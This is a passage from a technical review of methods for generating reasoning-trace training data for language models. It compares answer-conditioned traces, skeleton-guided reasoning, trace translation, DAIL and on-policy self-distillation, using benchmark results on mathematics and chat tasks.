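| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Plan a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The scores are rescaled so that traces written without the answer set the low end and the median of these four methods is 50. The differences were smaller before rescaling. The average entropy gap rose from 0.315 to 0.347 when the writer had to hide the answer, and the neutral traces reduced the answer's surprisal by only about 6%.

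Telling the model not to reveal the answer slightly reduced the number of words its trace shared with the answer, but made the trace more dependent on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to a finding from psychology that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they must keep checking for it. They suggest that a model that must avoid revealing an answer has to keep track of it at every token.

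Their follow-up tests only weakly support this explanation. With the larger Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8, and to 50.4 with threats. On the 4-billion-parameter model, two further baselines they label suppression variants had slightly smaller entropy gaps (0.304 and 0.299) than the neutral prompt. An earlier measure had also seemed to show that hiding the answer backfires. When they recalibrated it against traces written without the answer, the neutral and answer-hiding prompts scored about the same (10.9 and 10.7), and they stopped using it.

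Studies of the white bear effect in language models are also mixed. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that an instruction not to mention something made it consistently more accessible to the model immediately afterwards, and that longer distracting text strengthened the effect. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to detect a forbidden concept in the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The classifiers could still detect the concept when the model avoided the word, and more easily than when the prompt had never mentioned it.

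The effect of an instruction to hide the answer, though, should be measured against a prompt that shows the answer without forbidding it. In that comparison, Ramnauth and Scassellati found that forbidding a concept slightly lowered the model's average attention to it, although a few attention heads (the components that draw information from earlier text) attended to it more. Telling a model to hide the answer therefore leaves the answer active inside the model, but the evidence that this strengthens the answer's influence is weak.

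### Planning the steps before writing them

Peng and colleagues' alternative, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning, gives the writer something to follow other than the answer. The writer first produces a skeleton, a numbered list of steps. Each step has one of eight tags (planning, retrieval, inference, evaluation, summary, backtracking, reflection or branching) and a few words on what to do, without any results. The writer then expands the skeleton into a full trace. A skeleton for the remainder problem might look like this:

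> **Skeleton (illustration).** 1. Planning: look for a way to reduce the exponent. 2. Inference: find how often the remainders repeat. 3. Inference: use the cycle to reduce the exponent. 4. Evaluation: check the result with a second method.

"Use the fourth power" would break the rules, because it gives away a result. But the writer can see the answer at both stages, so nothing stops it from leaking in when the writer expands the skeleton. Peng and colleagues prove a limit only on what the skeleton itself can carry. For a skeleton $s$ with $n$ steps,

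$$I(a; s \mid x, n) \le n \log_2 8 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \epsilon_i$$

where $I$ is the information in bits that the skeleton gives about the answer, and $\epsilon_i$ is a limit on the information that the wording of step $i$ gives away. The tags alone can carry up to 3 bits per step, or 30 bits in ten steps. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 integers and takes only about 10 bits to specify, so the limit is no protection there. It means more for a long response.

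In practice the skeleton lowered all three anchoring scores. Prompted models sometimes omitted tags or leaked results into the skeleton, so Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned a teacher to write skeletons and traces reliably. They then trained students on traces for 100,000 LMArena questions. The table gives scores for Qwen3-8B on ArenaHard (open-ended requests graded by a model), MultiChallenge (long conversations), GPQA-Diamond (hard multiple-choice science questions) and AIME 2025.

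| Training traces | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | not given | not given | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Answer hidden | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Answer hidden, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton, prompted | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, fine-tuned teacher | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

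Skeleton-guided traces produced the best student on every test. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, acting as judges, also rated these traces as more self-contained than the neutral ones. Some of the fine-tuned teacher's lead may come from Qwen3-Max, because Peng and colleagues used that model's reasoning to build the teacher's training examples, while a different model wrote the traces for the other rows.

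Hiding the answer had mixed effects. It raised ArenaHard scores a little and lowered MultiChallenge scores, by 5 points in the version with threats.

### How much of the damage comes from seeing the answer

The most striking result in the table is the fall on AIME 2025 from 70.0% to 33.3%. Peng and colleagues take it as a sign that rationalized traces teach harmful habits, but also note that the training questions contained little competition-level mathematics. Fine-tuning on 100,000 chat questions could damage a model's mathematics even if the traces were perfect. Separating the two causes would require a student trained on forward traces for the same questions, which the AIME results do not include.

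Peng and colleagues made that comparison on ArenaHard, using 16,000 questions. With Qwen3-Max-Preview as the teacher, training on ordinary forward traces gave a score of 45.2, and training on answer-conditioned traces gave 44.0. With Kimi2.5 the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. Seeing the answer thus lowered the score by 1.2 points with the first teacher and 2.4 with the second. Hiding the answer closed the gap with the first teacher (45.5) but only part of it with the second (36.9). Prompted skeletons gave 48.2 and 39.6, higher than the best of three forward traces, which gave 46.7 and 39.2. For open-ended requests, the harm from a visible answer looks modest, and a better prompt can more than make up for it.

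The harm is much larger in mathematics. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B write traces for the same problems with two prompts, one containing only the problem and one that also gave the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only traces with the right answer, from the 935 problems for which both prompts produced one. They then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set, three times with different random seeds.

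| Test | Answer not shown to the writer | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Minerva (university science problems) | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple choice) | 37.6% | 40.2% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 54.8% | 54.0% |

Before training, the model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so training on its own forward traces did not lower its score, but training on its answer-conditioned traces lowered it by 16 points. The loss grew with difficulty, from nothing on the easiest level of MATH-500 to about 20 points on the two hardest. The answer-conditioned traces were shorter, but length does not explain the loss, because training on forward traces cut to the length of their answer-conditioned partners still gave 95.0%. In the same comparison for programming, where the writer saw a reference program and every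 accepted trace passed its tests, the loss was about 9 points.

The loss varied by model, from 1 to 30 points on MATH-500 across eight reasoning models. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, answer-conditioned traces raised accuracy from 79.6% to 82.4%, while forward traces raised it to 89.7%. A developer who tried only answer-conditioned traces would see an improvement and might never notice that forward traces produce a larger one.

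### The instruction matters more than the answer

Lee and colleagues then left the answer in the prompt and changed only the writer's instructions. When they told the writer to derive the result from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, the student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 78.9% to 90.7%. Two neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%, within about a point of the student trained on forward traces. Most of the harm therefore came from asking the writer to reason toward the answer.

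The instruction to derive first complicates the case against answer-hiding instructions, because it also asks the writer to hold the answer back, and it helped a great deal. It gives the writer a task to carry out, as a skeleton does, whereas Peng and colleagues' prompt mostly lists things the writer must not reveal. That difference may matter more than whether the prompt mentions concealment, but no experiment has tried both wordings on the same data.

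The main visible sign of rationalization in these traces was that the answer appeared early. The correct answer appeared in the first fifth of 47% of the answer-conditioned traces and 27% of the forward ones. Some forward traces reach it that soon because the problem is easy. Lee and colleagues split the answer-conditioned traces by whether the answer appeared in the first fifth and trained a student on each half. The student trained on early-answer traces scored 64.2% on MATH-500, and the other scored 86.2%. Students trained on forward traces for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the difference did not come from the problems.

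They also deleted the line in which each early trace first stated the answer, typically about 1.4% of its text. This alone raised the student's accuracy from 64.2% to 88.8%. The damage came from traces that stated the answer before deriving it. Lexical anchoring misses this because it ignores position, and every correct mathematical trace contains the answer somewhere. The result is therefore compatible with Peng and colleagues' view that shared words are a poor guide to the quality of a trace.

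Training on answer-conditioned traces also made the student more likely to state its eventual answer early. On new problems, given without answers, it did so in 49% of its responses, compared with 37% for the student trained on forward traces. It also failed to give any answer within the token limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student.

### Where a visible answer does little harm or helps

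The model could solve all 935 problems in this experiment without help. Lee and colleagues also tested hints the way STaR uses them, only on problems the model had failed. The extra traces covered new problems, yet accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 95.2% to 91.2%. The weaker DeepSeek model lost 1.5 points. These losses were much smaller than when every trace was answer-conditioned.

In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that hinted traces are still useful, because Qwen3-32B failed in all 64 attempts on about 13% of the hard AIME 2025 problems they tried. They let the teacher start without help, then give it a hint at the point in the first third of its attempt where its uncertainty rises most sharply, so the answer doesn't influence the start of the trace.

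HEAL also filters out traces with suspicious jumps. It divides each step's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is, by the surprisal of the answer once the step is in place. An ordinary step might have a perplexity of 3 and leave the answer with a surprisal of 2, which gives a ratio of 1.5. A sudden step such as "the fourth power is the useful one" might have a perplexity of 20 and leave a surprisal of 0.1, which gives 200. HEAL discards the fifth of the traces with the highest peak ratios. A real insight can also be unexpected and make the answer obvious, so the filter may remove some of the best traces along with the worst.

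Lee and colleagues found no loss on the two multiple-choice tests, and suggest this is because choosing an option takes little derivation. This result is less secure than the others because their set-up may have limited the model's reasoning. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond in their test, compared with 58.1% in Peng and colleagues'.

*Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a visible answer can help. The study trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages supplied in the prompt. Training on the model's own correct traces gave 42.6% exact matches, and STaR-style training with answer hints gave 51.0%. On a similar question set that the model had not trained on, the figures were 52.1% and 61.3%. The study compared whole training methods, so the hints may have helped partly by adding training examples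 for questions that the model had failed.

The task probably matters too. The passages already contain the facts, and knowing the answer helps the writer find the relevant ones. The student has the same passages, so it can learn to make the same connections. Li and colleagues did better still by giving the writer the answer only when the student's own attempt had failed, and by keeping the version that best helped an untrained copy of the student reach the right answer. This gave 58.4% on MuSiQue and 68.6% on the second set.

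### Translating answer-conditioned traces into forward ones

Another approach is to train a model to correct answer-conditioned traces, which take little compute to generate but are flawed. In *CoTranslator*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) start with about 285,500 mathematics problems. For an eighth of them, they pair an answer-conditioned trace with an accepted forward trace for the same problem, both written by the teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the translator, to turn answer-conditioned traces into forward ones. For every problem in the full set, the teacher then writes one answer-conditioned trace, the translator rewrites it, and the student trains on the rewritten version.

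In the notation used earlier, $g$ is the answer-conditioned writer and $\pi(r' \mid x, a^*)$ is the distribution of accepted forward traces. The translator $G$ should satisfy

$$\sum_{r} g(r \mid x, a^*)\, G(r' \mid r) \approx \pi(r' \mid x, a^*)$$

The translator receives only the trace $r$, without a separate copy of the question or the answer, so that it cannot solve the problem without using the trace. A trace that omits part of the problem may therefore be impossible to translate correctly.

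Tang and colleagues compared student models trained on four kinds of trace for the same problems. "Answer hidden" is the untranslated data, written with instructions to reason step by step and not reveal the answer until the end. The figures are average accuracies on six competition mathematics sets.

| Student | Rejection sampling | Translated | Answer hidden | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.2% | 27.5% | 21.7% | 7.7% |
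| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.1% | 39.2% | 36.9% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 35.6% | 30.5% | 28.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.3% | 36.1% | 34.7% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.4% | 32.2% | 31.9% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 32.0% | 31.3% | 10.1% |

Rejection sampling beat the untranslated answer-conditioned traces for every student, by 5.5 to 8.6 points. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' result at a scale about 300 times larger and with a different model as the teacher. Adding a threat of punishment to the answer-hiding instruction lowered the students' scores by another 2 to 5 points.

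Translation closed the gap completely for Qwen3-4B-Base and by about a third for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. For the four larger students it added between 0.3 and 1.9 points, and rejection sampling stayed 5 to 8 points ahead. Output from a 4-billion-parameter translator may not be good enough to train a larger model. An 8-billion-parameter translator did slightly worse than the smaller one, but Tang and colleagues tried it only with the smallest student.

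These results also help explain the AIME fall, because fine-tuning a strong reasoning model on another model's traces can evidently lower its score even when the model that wrote them never saw the answer. After training on accepted forward traces, Qwen3-8B scored 49.1% on AIME 2025, well below the 70.0% that Peng and colleagues measured before any training, although the two teams used different test settings.

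The translator needs both training and some mathematical ability. Tang and colleagues tested this with half of the problems. Students averaged 17.6% when trained on untranslated traces and 23.4% when trained on traces from the trained 4-billion-parameter translator. They averaged only 7.4% when the same model had no translation training and was just instructed to make the traces more natural, and between 9.6% and 12.2% with a trained 1.7-billion-parameter translator. This makes sense if translation has to supply missing steps. To repair the trace at the start of this section, a translator would have to replace the false reason about multiples of 4 with the 12-step cycle, which is not in the text it receives.

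### What translation saves

Tang and colleagues estimate, by counting arithmetic operations, that building the training data by translation took 36% of the compute of rejection sampling. The 36% includes generating the forward traces for the paired problems and training the translator. Once they had the translator, further datasets took 18%.

They did not test rejection sampling on the smaller budget, where a developer with limited compute would have to choose between the two methods. For Qwen3-4B-Base, halving the number of problems lowered the score by about 4 points, both with and without translation. If rejection sampling follows the same pattern, a rough estimate is that cutting its data to a third would lower the score by about 6 points, which would make translation the better use of the budget. For the larger students, a loss of that size would leave the two methods about equal.

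Another limit of the comparison is that it includes only problems with an accepted forward trace, which favours rejection sampling. This leaves out an advantage of answer-conditioned generation, which can produce traces for problems that sampling never solves. It is unknown whether translation works on those problems, because they have no accepted traces to train or check it on.

Tang and colleagues also used the same translator, without retraining, on a different set of mathematics problems, a different teacher and science questions.

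| Change | Student | Answer hidden | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mathematics problems | Qwen3-4B-Base | 23.6% | 28.3% |
| New mathematics problems | Qwen3-8B-Base | 30.3% | 31.9% |
| Kimi-K3 as teacher | Qwen3-4B-Base | 7.4% | 26.2% |
| Kimi-K3 as teacher | Qwen3-8B-Base | 10.7% | 29.7% |
| Science questions | Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Science questions | Qwen3-8B-Base | 24.9% | 29.2% |

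Changing the teacher had by far the largest effect. Kimi-K3 often stated the answer early and referred to the instruction to conceal it. Students trained on its untranslated traces did very badly, but translating the traces removed most of the damage. The same instruction had worked tolerably with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a prompt that suits one teacher may not suit another.

The science result is weaker than its averages suggest, because nearly all of the gain came from SciBench, a set of university-level calculation problems. The 8-billion-parameter student rose from 24.7% to 43.9% on SciBench but fell from 37.7% to 31.3% on olympiad science problems. These transfer tests show that translation improves answer-conditioned data, but none of them included rejection sampling, so they don't show how close the translated data comes to accepted forward traces.

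### Why skeletons failed on mathematics

Skeleton-guided traces were the best data in Peng and colleagues' experiments and by far the worst in Tang and colleagues'. These results conflict less than they appear to, because Peng and colleagues' skeleton method also left Qwen3-8B far below its starting point on AIME 2025, at 40.0% with prompting. It ranked first there only because the other answer-conditioned traces lowered the model's score even more.

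Tang and colleagues attribute the failure to the method's origins in general instruction following. A more specific cause may be that the traces are too short. Peng and colleagues' prompt asks for 6 to 12 steps of one or two sentences each, and the traces in their anchoring tests averaged about 356 tokens, which is enough to plan a chat response. DeepSeek-AI's accepted mathematics traces averaged more than 6,000 tokens. A student model that learns to reason in a few hundred tokens has little room to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again.

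The scores on AIME 2025 fit this explanation. Qwen3-8B scored 40.0% after training on skeleton-guided traces for chat questions, but only 12.6% after training on such traces for mathematics problems. If the only problem were a shortage of mathematics in the data, the model trained on mathematics problems should have scored higher. The comparison is rough because the teachers and test settings differed and Tang and colleagues do not report how long their skeleton-guided traces were.

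Grading probably adds to the contrast. A judge on ArenaHard can reward a well-organised response that differs from the reference, while a competition answer is either right or wrong. Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned teacher would probably not close the gap, because it improved on prompted skeletons by only 4 points on AIME 2025, and in Tang and colleagues' tests skeletons scored at least 14 points below the simple answer-hiding instruction. A fairer trial would keep the skeleton and let the writer use several thousand tokens on each mathematics problem.

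## Expanding an expert's solution into a reasoning trace

Unlike the bare answer, 9, the reference solution for the 7^100 problem includes the number 12 and the reduction to 7^4, so a writer that sees it only has to explain those steps. An expanded version might read like this.

> **Expanded solution (illustration).** Multiplying out 7^100 would take too long. If I can find a power of 7 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 13, I can ignore multiples of its exponent. Since 13 is prime and does not divide 7, Fermat's little theorem says that 7^12 leaves 1. I can split the exponent as 100 = 12 × 8 + 4 = 96 + 4. 7^96 is (7^12)^8, which leaves 1, so only 7^4 matters. 7^2 = 49 = 39 + 10, which leaves 10, so 7^4 leaves the same remainder as 10^2 = 100. Since 100 = 91 + 9, the answer is 9.

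This trace repairs three didactic shortcuts by explaining why 7^12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13, how the exponent 100 reduces to 4, and how 7^4 leaves 9. A writer that does not know Fermat's theorem can still take the first result from the solution, and might explain it by saying that 7 and 12 have no common factor. That reason is wrong, because 7 and 5 have no common factor either, and 7^5 leaves 11.

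A rationalization shortcut, as Mendes and colleagues call it, is a weak or missing step that jumps to a result the writer already knew. A model that takes one may have no valid step to offer, unlike an expert who takes a didactic shortcut and could fill the gap on request. A full solution allows more rationalization shortcuts than a bare answer, because the writer can jump to any of its intermediate results. Mendes and colleagues give an example in which the writer derived a result with an irrational part, then ignored that part to reach the known answer.

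### Earlier ways of rewriting solutions

Mendes and colleagues mention two forerunners. For Orca (2023), researchers used a strong model to produce fuller explanations for training a smaller model. For NuminaMath, a 2024 collection of 860,000 competition problems, researchers put solutions into a standard step-by-step format.

*OpenMathInstruct-1* (2024) describes an early way to keep the writer from copying results. Putting the written solution in the writer's prompt considerably raised the number of training problems with a correct generated solution, but the writer could copy the intermediate results. The project therefore had a model mask those results first. A masked solution to the remainder problem might read "7^A leaves remainder 1, so 7^100 leaves the same remainder as 7^B, which is C." The writer gets the plan but has to work out 12, 4 and 9 itself. Together with other prompts,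 this gave correct solutions for 6,978 of the 7,500 MATH training problems and all but four of the 7,473 in GSM8K.

In self-distillation fine-tuning, introduced in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), the student model rewrites each target text in its own words and then trains on that version, which is closer to what it would normally write. Mendes and colleagues note that this work mainly used easier datasets. Rewording may be enough for easy problems, but on hard ones the writer also has to supply missing reasoning.

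### Writing traces with Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning

Mendes and colleagues propose Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL) for problems the student model cannot solve. Expert solutions to such problems can cost more than $1,000 each, so DAIL is designed to work with a few hundred of them. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student with the expert solution in its prompt.

In direct sampling, the teacher writes the trace under instructions to reason "as if you are solving it for the first time", derive every intermediate number, and never cite the solution. This worked well for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, but Qwen3 models in thinking mode kept referring to the solution, and their traces contained fewer self-corrections than usual.

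For those models, Mendes and colleagues use mixed rollouts, which build the trace one token at a time:

1. The student sees the question and the trace so far, and proposes the next token.
2. The teacher, which also sees the solution, computes the probability it would give that token.
3. If the probability is at least 0.8, the token stays. Otherwise the teacher draws a token of its own.

Suppose the trace has reached "100 = 12 × 8 +" and the student proposes 6. The teacher gives 6 a probability of 0.01, so the rule rejects it and the teacher almost certainly writes 4.

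The threshold of 0.8 came from trials on the training problems. Values of 0.99 and above produced more correct traces, but also many mentions of the reference solution. Even 0.8 seems to leave the student very little influence. The probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1, so at most one token at any point can reach 0.8. As described, the procedure keeps the student's proposed token only where the teacher gave it a probability of at least 0.8, and the teacher chooses every other token. The procedure should therefore be a less random form of direct sampling, and it is hard to see how it preserves the student's style as intended.

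A full trace from a reasoning model can be tens of thousands of tokens long. Mendes and colleagues stop these traces after 256 tokens, which they judged long enough to set out the method, so the reasoning models train only on the beginning of each trace.

### Training the student to avoid shortcuts

The ordinary SFT loss would teach the student to reproduce any rationalization shortcuts in these traces. DAIL tries to prevent this with another frozen copy of the model, the negative reference, which is given the problem, the final answer and a list of intermediate results extracted by a simple text-matching program. For the remainder problem, the list would contain 7, 12, 1, 100 and 4, with no explanation of how they are related, so the negative reference is likely to jump from one number to the next.

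With $T$ for the teacher's next-token distribution, $N$ for the negative reference's and $\pi_\theta$ for the student's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,r)}\left[\sum_t \Big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, T) - \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, N)\Big)\right]$$

where the sum runs over the tokens of the expanded trace $r$. The first term pulls the student toward the teacher, and the second pushes it away from the negative reference. Mendes and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.1 after trying values up to 1 on 100 other AIME problems.

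For given earlier text and $\gamma$ below 1, the distribution that minimises the loss on one token is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{T}{N^{\gamma}}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

Suppose the teacher is equally likely to justify the claim about 7^12 or skip the justification, while the negative reference skips it 90% of the time. If each choice is a single token, the best student distribution gives the justification a probability of 56%, up from the teacher's 50%. The contrast with the negative reference makes a mild correction, but it applies at every token.

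### Results on problems the student had failed

Mendes and colleagues built two training sets. One has 417 AIME problems from 1985 to 2023 that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 32 times in a row, with solutions written by an online community. The other has 669 olympiad proof problems, with solutions by Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team.

The table compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on the AIME problems with GRPO on the same problems and on DeepScaleR, which has more than 40,000 problems. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@128.

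| Training | IMO-AnswerBench (400 problems) | BeyondAIME (100) | AIME 2024 and 2025 (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.8% / 33.5% | 4.1% / 41.0% | 9.8% / 51.7% |
| GRPO, same problems | 7.7% / 32.8% | 4.2% / 40.0% | 9.0% / 53.3% |
| GRPO, DeepScaleR | 7.7% / 27.8% | 4.9% / 27.0% | 12.0% / 41.7% |
| DAIL | 6.4% / 37.8% | 4.3% / 46.0% | 8.8% / 63.3% |

DAIL gave the best pass@128 on all three sets, but pass@1 barely changed and fell slightly on two of them. The DAIL model beat the starting model on every set only with eight or more attempts. It is therefore mainly useful when a checker can pick out a correct answer from many attempts.

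The gains also come from few problems. With 128 attempts at each problem, the DAIL model solved about 17 more problems than the starting model on IMO-AnswerBench, five more on BeyondAIME and seven more on the AIME sets.

Direct SFT on the expert solutions made the model worse than before training. It also gave some of the highest scores on the training problems, so the model seems to have memorised the solutions without learning methods it could use on other problems. STaR-style training with answer hints lowered test scores too. On problems this hard, knowing the answer apparently did not help the model find a valid derivation.

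A further test on BeyondAIME examined the parts of the loss separately. Pass@128 was 41% before training, 44% after training only toward the teacher, and 46% with the full loss. Training toward the negative reference lowered it to about 38%. This supports the view that jumping between known results is harmful, though the contrast accounts for only two of the five percentage points gained. Averaged over the three test sets, the contrastive loss also beat ordinary SFT on the same expanded traces. Mixed rollouts improved results for Qwen3-8B and slightly worsened them for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

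The student needs some initial ability. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much weaker at mathematics, had a pass@128 of 24% on BeyondAIME both before and after DAIL. The model may have been unable to explain the steps in the solutions.

### Gains under short token budgets

Mendes and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the olympiad proofs and tested them with limits of 512 to 4,096 tokens, after which the model had to give its answer. The trained models solved about as many problems within 128 attempts as the original models did with twice the token limit. The researchers attribute this to the directness of expert solutions. A Llama-based reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also improved, from 45% to 57% on BeyondAIME at 4,096 tokens.

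These budgets are short for a reasoning model. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured an average of 13,054 tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems of moderate difficulty. The DAIL results therefore show how well a model answers when interrupted early. Training on 256-token openings that go straight to the main idea might help a lot under those conditions but much less when the model can finish.

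Mendes and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a Qwen model on equally short traces from a larger teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B. With a budget of 512 tokens, pass@128 was 18% with DAIL and 15% with the teacher's traces. DAIL's advantage had disappeared by 1,024 tokens, and at 4,096 tokens pass@128 was 49% with DAIL and 55% with the teacher's traces. But DAIL doesn't need a larger model, which matters most to developers whose own model is already among the strongest.

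Mendes and colleagues also report higher pass@128 on GPQA-Diamond as a sign that the training carries over to science. But the questions have four options, so a model guessing at random would almost certainly pick the right one at least once in 128 tries. Pass@1 is more informative there, and it changed by at most about a point.

### How much of the solution the writer sees

Kim and colleagues show that a model's writing style depends heavily on its prompt. They took 100 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between an eighth and half of the time, and gave the model different versions of a correct solution. The last column counts words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

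| In the writer's prompt | Accuracy | Average tokens | Hesitation words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Correct solution without its hidden reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Correct solution with its hidden reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct traces written with the full reasoning in view, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Training on 800 correct traces written from the question alone left it at 51.0%. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar loss when a model trains on its own correct traces with expressions of doubt suppressed, so the lack of expressed doubt probably causes part of the harm.

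An expert's solution is closer to the middle row, because it also omits the search. In that condition, the writer kept most of its usual length and hesitation, and its accuracy more than doubled. Kim and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on those traces, which would have been the most relevant test. Mendes and colleagues observed that Qwen3 corrected itself less when it could see an expert solution, which suggests that some of the harm would remain.

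### Adapting or rewriting text the developer already has

Other methods from 2026 also adapt the training text to the student but focus less on supplying missing steps. *Learning to Adapt SFT Data for Better Reasoning Generalization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a copy of the student to rewrite solutions. The reward is highest when the rewritten solution reaches the right answer and contains few tokens to which the original student assigns low probability. Rule-based checks lower the reward for tricks that avoid real reasoning.

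They tested this with solutions to the harder problems in MATH. Training Qwen3-0.6B on the original solutions lowered its average score on arithmetic, logic and programming tests by 9.55 points, another case where direct SFT on good solutions made a model worse. Training on the adapted solutions raised the average by 2.80 points, to 58.4%, compared with 56.5% for STaR.

The student models had only about half a billion parameters, and many of the tests were far easier than competition mathematics. On harder problems, the reward could work against the purpose of expert data. In the remainder problem, a model that does not know why the number 12 matters gives it a low probability, but 12 is what the solution has to teach. The reward's tolerance allows some improbable tokens, but it does not distinguish an insight from an unfamiliar phrase.

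Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Self-Rewriting into Large Language Model Reasoning Reinforcement*, use reference solutions only to check answers. During GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times. If all the attempts in the first half of the batch are right, the model rewrites that reasoning to be more organised, coherent and accurate, then answers again. Training rewards the rewritten versions that still lead to the right answer and gives the originals no reward.

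For Qwen3-8B, this rewriting cut the average response from 4,243 to 2,293 tokens and raised accuracy from 78.2% to 78.8% over four benchmarks, although the prompt contains no instruction to be brief. Because the model rewrites reasoning only for problems it already solves reliably, the method improves how it explains solutions it can already find but cannot teach it new ones.

### Scoring the student's attempts instead of writing data

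A trace written with the solution in view may contain steps the student would never take. On-policy self-distillation avoids the problem by having the student write the text and using the solution only to score it. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, start with an attempt $y$ written by the student from the question alone. A frozen copy of the model, with the reference solution $s$ in its prompt, reads the attempt and computes its own probabilities for each next token. The basic loss is

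$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(T(\cdot \mid x, s, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Suppose the student's attempt has reached "100 = 12 × 8 +", where the student gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 6 a probability of 0.4. The copy that sees the solution gives them 0.98 and 0.02. Minimising the loss raises the student's probability of 4 at the token where it might make a mistake. Reinforcement learning on final answers would give the same reward to every token in the attempt.

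Zhao and colleagues compared the method with SFT on the same solutions and with GRPO. The table gives average accuracy on three competition sets, with GRPO at its best point in training.

| Model | Before training | SFT | GRPO | Self-distillation, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% |

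SFT lowered the average for every model. Self-distillation clearly helped the smallest model and was slightly behind GRPO on the other two. It used far less text than GRPO, with one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem instead of eight attempts of up to 16,000.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) compared having a teacher model write training texts for a student with having it score the student's own attempts. The teacher was a model with an example solution in its prompt. On a task about choosing the right software tool, it succeeded every time, compared with 42% without the example. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's texts worked better than SFT on the original examples, but their method, which has the teacher score the student's attempts, worked better still. They also trained a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical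 examples that contained no reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while their method raised it to 43.7%.

Their method takes about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long to run. A 3-billion-parameter model was too weak to learn much from the examples in its prompt and did worse with this method than with SFT. The student also picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", although its own prompt contained no such text. Ignoring the first few tokens of each response during training mostly removed these phrases.

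Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, replace the expert solution with error messages or one of the student's own successful attempts. On science questions and tool use, their method averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, with much shorter responses. When Kim and colleagues applied the same algorithm to mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lost about 40% of its accuracy on AIME 2024. They suggest that short, confident reasoning is enough when test questions resemble the training ones. The chemistry questions fall into six types, whereas new kinds of problem keep appearing in competition mathematics.

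Mendes and colleagues tried a version of DAIL that trains on the student's own attempts, but the student learned very slowly from their small set of hard problems. If every attempt goes wrong early, the copy given the solution mostly scores continuations of a bad start, whereas written traces at least show the student a route to the answer.

### Whether the student learns from the solution

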